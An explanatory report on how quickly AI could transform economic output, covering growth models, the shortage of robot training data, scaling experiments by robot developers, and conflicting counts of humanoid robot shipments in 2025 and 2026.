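# How fast an economy could change once AI overcomes its data limits, and the part humanoid robots would play

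## What the question is, and how speed is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learned to write and program from a vast stock of text that people had already produced. No comparable stock exists for physical work such as wiring a house or loading a truck, and most jobs call for some of it. Economists and robotics researchers therefore ask how quickly production would change if AI overcame that shortage, and how far the supply of humanoid robots would set the pace. (A humanoid robot, also called an android, is a general-purpose robot with roughly human shape and reach.)

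Estimates differ widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that the physical output of a fully automated economy could double about once a year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) project that incomes would be only a few percent above their existing trend by 2040 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

Part of the gap comes from asking different questions. Binder's yearly doubling counts goods in an economy where machines already do all the work. Jones and Tonetti measure income per person, starting from the present, and assume machines take over gradually.

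### Four steps from capable AI to higher output

The phrase "speed of transformation" covers four separate events: AI passes a capability threshold, manufacturers build robots in quantity, firms reorganise around them, and total output grows. Different things can delay each one, so knowing when AI will become capable is not enough to predict when the economy will become richer.

The capability threshold is the point at which AI, with suitable machines, can do most human tasks at a competitive cost. A shortage of training data could delay it, and so could high prices, since a robot that folds laundry at ten times a worker's wage would change very little. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that replacing workers across the economy takes both software that can do office work and robots that can fix a leaking toilet.

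Building the robots takes factories, parts and machine tools. Binder notes that the present economy has few autonomous robots and that the tools for making more are also scarce. Even with investors competing to pay for them, he expects overall production to take several years to double. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, physical expansion also starts after the surge in AI capability and proceeds more slowly. Its first stage needs no robots because AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, so some of the gain could come before humanoid robots are available.

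Then firms have to change how they work. Diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, households and countries, has usually been slow. Charles (Chad) Jones, the Stanford growth economist who wrote the paper with Tonetti, explains why in *Chad Jones* (2025), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk. Electricity and computers took decades to raise output because factories needed new layouts and companies needed new forms of organisation. Binder thinks AI workers will spread faster, more like an arrival of skilled labourers than like the railway. He adds that a few years' lag hardly matters when nobody knows whether the AI itself will come in 2030 or 2050. His comparison is most convincing for software. Factories are harder to change because someone must either rebuild them or find robots that fit the spaces people used to occupy, and the need to fit those spaces is much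 of the case for giving robots a human shape.

Even after all this, total output can lag because of weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything else. Things that AI does not make abundant can also limit output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists land, natural resources and the pace of political change among these. The growth rate also depends on how much of the new output people consume and how much they reinvest in machines.

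The steps overlap. A warehouse robot can pay for itself long before any machine does most human tasks, and recordings of its work help train the next one. Still, people seem to disagree mainly about the later steps. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

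### Two data limits

An AI system reaches a data limit when it stops improving at a task because too little suitable training data exists. Language models and robots face different data limits.

Written text is the scarce data for language models. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that if current trends continue, the largest training sets will match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They suggest that progress could continue beyond that point through text that models generate themselves, learning transferred from subjects where data is plentiful, and methods that extract more from each example.

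Robot developers are short of recorded physical action. The recordings have to pair camera footage with the commands sent to the motors, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds contact, failure, recovery and the final physical effect to what should be recorded, and notes that this data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. People had already written text for their own purposes, so builders of language models only had to collect and sort it.

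Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. The Robot Report has since put the real-world data for GEN-1, a 2026 robot model from the start-up Generalist AI, at half a million hours, or about 57 years of continuous recording. Even that figure, which comes from the company, is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total for text and images. An hour of reading and an hour of motion may not teach a model equal amounts, so the comparison indicates the rough size of the shortage but not when it will end.

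Passing the first limit does not get AI past the second. A language model can describe how to pick up a wet glass, for example, but the description contains no grip force and no record of the glass starting to slip. Some knowledge carries over. According to *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026), developers typically start with a model trained on web images, text or video, then adapt it with a comparatively small amount of robot data. The robot learns to recognize objects and instructions from the web data, but not the physics of contact for its own hand.

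Simulation and online video, the obvious substitutes, have the same gap. Goldberg writes that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people working with their hands, but software cannot reliably recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional video. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) argues that researchers should focus on converting such material into contacts, actions and goals that a robot can use, instead of relying mainly on new robot demonstrations.

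Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning, and could operate a machine if given one. On this view, such a system would not need a huge archive of robot motion because it would learn on the job. The argument works for AI as he defines it, with those skills included, but applies much less to a system that has only overcome the shortage of text.

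### Capital, labour and tasks

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment used in production. Labour is human working time. A robot counts as capital even when it does a worker's former job, and much of the argument depends on that classification.

A task is one piece of work that production requires, such as tilling the soil. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either capital or labour can do each task, and the amount done is

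output of task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers).

A firm uses machines for a task when a dollar spent on them gets more of it done than a dollar spent on wages. Automation means switching a task from labour to capital, and it happens when machines become good enough or cheap enough relative to people. In this model, the list of tasks stays fixed while the methods change. Farmers, for example, first tilled by hand, then used an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors.

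Full automation means that machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines. This is stricter than the capability threshold, which requires only that they can do most tasks. Which tasks count depends on the part of the economy being considered. Binder's calculation concerns industry, so it does not require robots that can replace babysitters, but full automation of the whole economy would.

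Full automation does not require humanoid robots. Binder expects mostly robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. Humanoid robots matter most where work continues in places designed for people.

Work does not always divide neatly into separate tasks. Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist, gave an example in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. A colleague had to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself saved time. When tasks depend on each other like this, automation may bring no visible gain until machines can do all of them, and the gain may then come rather suddenly.

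### Why workers and ideas limit growth now

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks the reader to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most. Output rises, but a second billion helps less, and after ten billion the next batch does almost nothing because nobody is left to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In a common textbook formula, with capital earning a third of income, doubling all machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%, whereas doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

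This is why an economy does not build factories as fast as it can. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would stand empty.

Rich countries have kept growing anyway because of new ideas. Unlike a laptop, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so billions benefit from a vaccine that was designed once. But ideas come from people and get harder to find, so in Jones's account long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of people looking for them. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in that time without changing that rate for long.

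Workers that factories can build would loosen both constraints. Robots could staff the additional factories, and those factories could build more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit the use of machines. In Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the remaining constraint is how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Separately, AI could do research and produce more ideas, and better ideas would pay for more AI researchers. Davidson compares this with the centuries before about 1880, when new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. The two routes are independent, and Binder's yearly doubling uses only the first, because it assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself.

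### Growth rates and doubling times

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate of growth. The formula depends on how the rate compounds. For a rate *r* that compounds once a year, it is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*).

For a rate *g* that compounds continuously, with growth adding to itself at every instant, it is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ *g*, or about 0.69 ÷ *g*.

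At ordinary rates the choice makes almost no difference. At the rates in this debate it makes a large one.

| Rate per year | Doubling time, yearly compounding | Doubling time, continuous compounding | Size after ten years (yearly; continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.1 years | 1.34 times; 1.35 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 14 times; 20 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 8.3 months | 1,024 times; about 22,000 times |

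The 3% row is roughly the world economy's growth rate since 1900, and Davidson defines explosive growth as 30%. Output that doubles every year grows at a rate of 100% with yearly compounding, or 69% with continuous compounding. Trammell calculates that 25 years of growth at 30% makes an economy about 700 times larger with yearly compounding and 1,800 times larger with continuous compounding.

A gain over trend has to be spread over the years it took to build up before it can be compared with an annual growth rate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's result, in which output is 4% above trend by 2040. Over fourteen years, that is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

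### Physical output and GDP

Physical output is the quantity of things produced, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours of electricity or numbers of robots. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of all final goods and services, and real GDP adjusts that total for price changes. Physical output and real GDP usually rise together, but they can grow at different rates when some prices collapse, because real GDP growth is an average of each product's growth, weighted by the product's share of spending.

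Suppose factory goods make up 10% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Real GDP grows by about 11%. Now suppose factory goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 2%. If their quantity doubles again and everything else again grows by 1%, real GDP grows by only about 3%, because each good's growth is weighted by its share of spending.

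Jones reports that computers' share of US GDP fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even as the number of computers rose sharply, because prices fell faster than quantities rose. Trammell writes that a new product typically starts with a tiny share of spending, gains share as it becomes affordable, and loses it once people have about as much as they want, as happened with food. If spending keeps moving to whatever is still scarce, measured growth could stay moderate for a while even under full automation. He doubts that this could keep growth near its present rate indefinitely.

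Trammell also points out that two economies could start identical and end identical, yet record different total growth in real GDP because they invented the same products in a different order.

For these reasons, Binder counts goods instead of using GDP. If the output of every product doubles, total output has doubled whatever the prices are, so he doesn't need to weight products by price. But an economy growing at its maximum rate makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and all of these could double in a year while households had little more to consume.

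## Experiments on whether robots can get enough training data

### What developers did about the shortage of text

Language models faced a data shortage first. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and expected training sets to reach that size within a window that begins in 2026. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, had already moved the date later after learning that carefully filtered web pages make good training text and that developers can train a model on the same text several times. But developers often train a small model on far more text than its size calls for, because the finished model is cheaper to run. Silicon Canals notes that a modest amount of this could use up the stock by 2027.

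Laboratories responded partly by letting models generate their own training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. AlgeriaTech's *The Internet Has Been Read. Now What?* credits this method with much of the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Synthetic data, which software generates, also adds to the supply. So by 2026 the amount of human text was no longer a good guide to when language models would stop improving.

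A robot can practise too, but only in real time, and someone has to clean up when it drops or breaks something.

### The 100,000-year gap and the argument over it

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is how long a person would need to take in the training data of a large vision-language model (one that handles pictures as well as text). He credits the conversion from data into years to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time.

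Goldberg compares ChatGPT's training data with one year of robot data. People collected the robot data in less than a year through teleoperation, steering robots by remote control. At that pace, he writes, collecting a robot training set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

Data collection soon sped up. In November 2025, about ten weeks after Goldberg's editorial appeared, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a training set of 270,000 hours, or 31 years, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Those recordings came mostly from devices that people wore, so they are a different kind of data from what Goldberg counted. Even so, at 10,000 hours a week the company would need about 1,700 years to match his total. Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, still treat the shortage as the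 central problem, especially for work that needs dexterity.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to paid work before they are general-purpose and having them record data as they go. Older engineering methods make this possible. Engineers write separate modules for planning motion, cleaning up sensor readings and calculating joint angles, and they can test and repair each one on its own. Learned models then handle what those methods cannot. Once the robot does one job reliably, the company moves on to a similar job. Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting machines both follow this approach. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in the argument.

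*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a debate on whether its title is true. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the two sides. Daniela Rus argued that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behaviour engineers previously had to program by hand.

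Leslie Kaelbling replied that robots without explicit models may work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Aude Billard said that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park added that researchers can use knowledge of forces and motion to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg wanted both models and data, because he had seen robots trained on raw data alone struggle with rare cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

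Much of this disagreement is about timing. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, while Tedrake, on the other side of the debate, thinks solving robotics may take decades. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, by a roboticist who used to favour hand-built planning methods, predicts that data will win "eventually". By contrast, The Robot Report lists Elon Musk and Jensen Huang among the technology leaders who expect humanoid robots to replace factory workers within a few years.

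How fast the economy changes depends partly on whether one model can learn most jobs from data. If it can, many kinds of work could become automatable at about the same time. If each new use instead needs its own engineering, robots will spread one job at a time.

### How developers train a robot foundation model

A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Most developers build one by adding a smaller network, which produces the movements, to a vision-language model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) has a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a motion network with 860 million.

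Each training example contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction, and the short run of movements that came next. The model predicts those movements from the rest, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded movements more probable. In symbols, developers look for the parameters *θ* that maximise the average, over all recordings, of

log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *l*),

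where *o* is what the robot observes, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the next run of movements, and *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to *a*. When the robot works, the motion network starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory in a few steps. The robot carries out some of that trajectory, looks again and makes a new prediction.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the order of training. In the first stage, people carrying handheld grippers with cameras did tasks in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, producing more than 100,000 hours of recordings. Writing captions by hand would have cost too much, so another AI model described how the scene changed in each clip, finishing the whole collection in about two weeks.

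The second stage used about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from Xiaomi's own robots. In this stage, the model learned to control a real robot arm instead of a handheld gripper, and to follow the commands people normally give. A developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a few hours of data from one new task.

Robots' failed attempts used to be hard to train on, because a model that learns from good and bad examples together tends to produce something in between. Physical Intelligence labels its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When a robot is put to work, the operator prompts it for top quality and no mistakes. This makes it possible to train on the clumsy attempts of earlier robots, which any large fleet would produce in plenty.

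*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the research team of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, divides robot control into two parts. The first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, and it can learn from video without motor commands. The second works out which movement would produce that scene, and it can learn from robot recordings without instructions.

### Four sources of data

Teleoperation gives the most direct match between what a robot sees and what its motors do, but it ties up a robot and an operator for every hour recorded. The hardware has become cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* puts a mobile kit with four arms at just over $30,000, about what a single research arm cost a few years earlier. The operator's time has not fallen in price as much. Operators also work through a delay, with a poor view and no sense of touch, so Generalist finds their movements slower and less fluid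 than ordinary human ones. Xiaomi says the recordings also tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and rooms.

Developers can collect training data without a robot by using video of people. Internet video lacks exact finger movements, so developers now make their own first-person recordings, or give people grippers and wearable devices that track the hand. Xiaomi collected about 7,200 hours of data on its own robots and more than 100,000 with handheld grippers, which gives a rough idea of how much cheaper the grippers are.

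Generalist went further by training the base version of GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people at work and no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from about 38,100 hours of public data, made up of open robot datasets and first-person human video, and suggests that the data barrier may be lower than people assume. Ordinary cameras still don't record how hard the fingers press, so Rus's laboratory fits volunteers with sensors that record fingertip pressure and gaze while they cook, but this brings back the cost of special equipment.

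Simulation is the fastest source of robot training data. According to AlgeriaTech, the chip maker NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. That is nearly 600 times faster than recording them live. Simulation still does poorly at reproducing contact with objects.

NVIDIA has also used an AI model to generate synthetic recordings of actions that its robots had never performed. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.5, its model for humanoid robots, succeeded on 38.3% of attempts across 12 new kinds of action after being trained partly on these recordings, compared with 13.1% for the previous version. Synthetic data can probably extend the range of actions a robot will attempt, but most attempts still failed.

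Commercial robots earn money that covers the cost of recording their data. Ambi's 22 years of recordings come to about 193,000 hours, far more than the teleoperation set Goldberg cites as the largest. These recordings lack variety, because a sorting machine handles new parcels every day but does the same job in the same place. A welding robot's work varies even less, and factories save little of the data such machines record. A robot must also be good enough for somebody to pay for it before it can collect data this way.

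### Does skill rise with data?

To measure the effect of more data, researchers can train copies of one model on larger and larger sets of recordings and give every copy the same test. AgiBot and Xiaomi did this. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) applies the method to first-person video of people, from 100 to 50,000 hours. Generalist and NVIDIA have published comparisons between successive models, which are harder to interpret because the design changed along with the data. For example, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tests how little instruction the company's August 2026 model needs for a new task.

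In every row of the table, the developers of the model also ran the test.

| Experiment | Training data | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | 100 tasks; unseen scenes, lighting and objects | 17.1% rising to 44.1% |
| Xiaomi, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | none to 20,000 hours of handheld recordings | 4 household tasks; unseen rooms and objects | 26% rising to 75% |
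| *Open-HumanWAM* | up to 50,000 hours of human video, then robot data | Simulated tasks | 92% in clean scenes, 69% in randomised ones |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | 500,000 hours, plus 1 hour per task | 3 tasks, each with its own fine-tuning | 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% without pretraining |
| Generalist, GEN-1.5 | Hours not stated | 10 short tasks | 59% after one demonstration, 83% after 5 minutes of data |
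| NVIDIA, GR00T N1.5 | Hours not stated | Humanoid robot puts the requested fruit on a plate | 83.0%, against 43.3% for GR00T N1 |

AgiBot ran the broadest test. Its model's success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 22.6% with 1,200 hours, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The curve showed no sign of flattening, so the model had not reached a data limit on these tasks. However, the experiment varied only the last stage of training. Every version started from the same components, which had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of video and robot motion, so even the 300-hour version relied on far more than 300 hours of data. The versions trained on more data may also have had more computing time.

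AgiBot repeated the test on another robot that supplied less than 2% of the data for that last stage, and its success rate still rose from 13.4% to 31.1%. If skills carry over between robots with different bodies, a manufacturer doesn't have to collect all its training data again for each new humanoid model.

The averages combine skills with very different success rates. Wiping had 824 hours of training data and succeeded 76.7% of the time, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and succeeded 3.3% of the time. Zips had 16 hours, and the robots failed all 240 attempts to work one.

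Across 19 skills, the team found that skills with ten times as many hours of data had about seven times the odds of success (successes divided by failures). By that relationship, a skill that works 10% of the time would work about 44% of the time with ten times the data. Some of the skills are harder than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hours caused the difference. But several skills also improved markedly as their own data grew. The success rate for straightening objects stayed at zero through 5,000 total hours of training and reached 30% at 30,000.

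In Xiaomi's experiment, training on more handheld recordings raised the robot's success rate quickly at first and then more slowly. The rate rose from 26% without the recordings to 53% with 2,500 hours of them and 75% with 20,000 hours. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 percentage points. The tests used rooms and objects that were new to the robot, but the second stage of training had included the same four tasks.

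Xiaomi's model scored far below the 75% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks that test precision, memory and long sequences, among other things. It succeeded 13.9% of the time, the best result of the ten models in the company's comparison.

Other groups also find that robots perform better with more training data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains as real robot data from nine kinds of robot increases from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* finds a log-linear relationship between hours of human video and robot success, so each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of percentage points. Starting from 100 hours, the first such increase takes 900 more hours of video, and the second takes another 9,000.

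Generalist gives its version as a formula. If *D* is the amount of pretraining data, the error in the model's predicted movements is

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> ÷ *D*)<sup>α</sup>,

where *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants that the company fits to each group of tasks. Suppose *α* were 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration. Doubling the data would then cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times more data. An improvement can be perfectly predictable and still very expensive. The formula also describes errors in predicted movement, which is a different thing from how often the robot finishes the job, although Generalist did find that more pretraining raised success on real robots too. Model size matters as well: its 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

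GEN-1's 99% average is the highest figure in the table, but it covers the narrowest range of tasks. These are servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, and Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached that level. The company also credits better algorithms, so the gain over GEN-0 cannot all come from the extra data.

A model from Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts on a type of robot it had never been trained to do laundry with, and did about as well as expert operators steering that robot for the first time. It also did a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, while a person coached it through the steps. If robots can recombine skills like this, developers won't need recordings of every job.

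### Why hours may be the wrong measure

Goldberg's 100,000-year gap equals about 876 million hours. If 100,000 robots each recorded 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day, they would gather 400 million hours a year and close the gap in a little over two years. At the same rate per robot, a fleet of 1,000 would need more than 200 years.

Framed this way, the data gap depends mostly on how many robots are at work. If the robots already do useful jobs, recording them costs almost nothing extra. If people have to steer them, wages for 876 million hours would total about $17.5 billion at an assumed $20 an hour, which the largest technology companies could afford. However, it is far from clear that so many hours are necessary, or that they would be enough.

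Xiaomi reached 75% on its four tasks after 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, about 0.002% of Goldberg's total. Its model had already learned from web data what a shoe is. Nobody has shown that physical skill needs as much data as language did.

Variety seems to matter more than volume. Generalist concluded this after training models on eight datasets from different suppliers, and AgiBot's trouble with zips fits it, since thousands more hours of wiping would probably not have helped much. *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that a recording loses some of its value each time training reuses it, a rule first worked out for language models that also holds for robot models. The models in that experiment also did poorly under changed lighting and viewpoints unless their training had included such changes.

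Precision may need a different kind of data. A robot trained in ten thousand kitchens may find the socket but still be unable to push the plug in. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) separates the breadth of a robot's abilities from their precision. Earlier experiments showed that success in new places grows predictably with the number of places and objects in the training data. Precision depends on the quality of the recorded movements, a limit that the developers of RT-2, an earlier Google model, also acknowledged.

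Counting the tasks, objects and places for which a robot has enough good examples would be more useful than counting hours. On that count, 100,000 robots sorting parcels would add much less than their 400 million hours a year suggest. The same fleet spread across homes, building sites and repair shops would add far more, but today's robots are least able to do enough useful work there to cover their cost.

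### From test results to reliable work

These experiments are good evidence that robot skill grows with data, that it keeps growing up to at least tens of thousands of hours, and that some of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar rooms and objects. They are much weaker evidence about reliability, partly because the tests are small. AgiBot ran each task ten times per model and robot. A robot with a true success rate of 95% has about a 60% chance of passing all ten tries, so ten tries cannot distinguish a fairly good robot from one that almost never fails.

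Generalist's long demonstrations are more informative. GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help, and if that run was typical, the robot probably needs help less than once in 600 attempts. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but this is weaker evidence of reliability because a robot that failed one time in 30 could occasionally do the same. The company chose which runs to show, so they may not be typical.

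Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. At that rate, a robot that folded a box every 12 seconds, about GEN-1's speed, would spoil three an hour. Ambi's machines also drop a parcel a few times an hour, and the business works because a person can step in. The same failure rate would be far worse for a robot wiring a house, where a mistake might go unnoticed until the wall is closed.

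Longer jobs make this harder. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake about 82% of the time, unless it can notice and correct errors. GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 both show some ability to recover, for example by putting down a badly held washer and picking it up again. Most of the tests still involve tasks that last seconds or minutes, under conditions the developers set up. Months of ordinary work for paying customers would provide better evidence, because customers have their own reasons to track failures.

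## What humanoid robots do at work now, and how many there are

Few humanoid robots do that kind of work yet. Makers now ship tens of thousands a year, but most go to laboratories, data-collection centres and entertainment venues. The factories that have them are mostly running trials.

### How many there are

Estimates for 2025 range from about 7,000 humanoid robots to more than 20,000. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. It has compiled robot statistics for three decades but has only just begun to count humanoids. According to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the Federation counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. Its total includes robots for industrial and professional service use but excludes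 consumer and military robots.

Other organisations count every humanoid, whoever buys it. The market-research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Forbes used Omdia's data to give a more exact total of 13,317, according to Particle.news' *Omdia Names Agibot No. 1 in 2025 Humanoid Robot Shipments*. Omdia's competitors IDC and Counterpoint Research published their own totals in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), respectively. The bank UBS's estimate appears in Wallstreetcn's *UBS* (2026). Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated production for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, and Wang (2026) did the same for the research firm Interact Analysis in *Humanoid Robot Production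 Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*.

| Counted by | Total for 2025 | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | About 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional service use | The Business Times |
| Forbes, from Omdia data | 13,317 | Shipments | Particle.news |
| Epoch AI | About 16,000 | Production | Denain and Rivière |
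| Counterpoint Research | About 16,000 | Installations | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Shipments, including humanoids on wheels | IDC |
| UBS | About 18,600 | Shipments | Wallstreetcn |
| Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | Production | Wang |

Estimates differ partly because they count robots at different stages. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, according to the company prospectus cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). Omdia's January report put the company's figure at only 4,200. All About Industries' *Humanoid robots* (2026) adds that some totals may include orders for delivery in later years, while others miss deliveries.

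Those who count humanoid robots also disagree about what qualifies. Unitree excludes its two-armed wheeled robots from its total, according to BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race*, while the Federation and IDC both count wheeled robots. The robots counted also vary in size. IDC credited Agibot, the other large maker, with about 5,200 robots in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full size, CGTN (2026) reported. Counterpoint mentions a small model, Bumi, which costs less than $1,600 and is meant more for company and movement than for work.

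Estimates of shipments diverged further in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 worldwide for the first half of the year. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026), published by Taiwan's DIGITIMES, gives the same total. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But in August Zhang Feng, head of an industry body called the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, announced that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Liao notes that the committee's report did not disclose how it counted.

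The lower totals look more plausible. Counterpoint estimates that Agibot shipped about 9,700 robots in those six months and Unitree more than 7,000. If that is right, China's other makers would have had to ship over 23,000 to reach the committee's total, but Counterpoint estimates that all other makers worldwide shipped only about 5,000. Counterpoint's figure for Agibot also fits the company's statement that its total production rose from 5,000 to 15,000 robots in the six months to June. The committee may have included robots that makers kept for themselves, which some counts exclude. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for example, leave out prototypes, trial units and internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

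The latest count, also from Counterpoint, is more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Adding the 16,000 from 2025 and the fewer than 2,000 built in 2024 gives a world total of perhaps 55,000 humanoid robots, if nearly all of them still work. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the number of industrial robots in operation at 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025.

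### Who buys them

According to Counterpoint, over 60% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, or roughly 4,000 robots combined worldwide.

That was still an increase. According to IDC, more than 85% of 2025 deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Wang estimates that only about 10% of the robots built that year, or some 2,000, went into real-world applications. Smart Analytics Global gives a much higher figure for 2026, putting industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of first-half shipments. This could fit Counterpoint's breakdown if "commercial" includes robots hired to dance in shopping centres, but WAM doesn't define the term.

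A humanoid robot in a factory may not be doing production work. Susanne Bieller, the Federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for AI models. Carmakers are among the main early adopters, and she said their pilot projects use "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

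Some of these pilots would probably not exist if companies judged them on cost alone. Wang finds that government subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships drove most of the projects running at the end of 2025. A company that owns a stake in a robot maker, or sells it parts, has a reason to host a trial even if the robot saves no labour.

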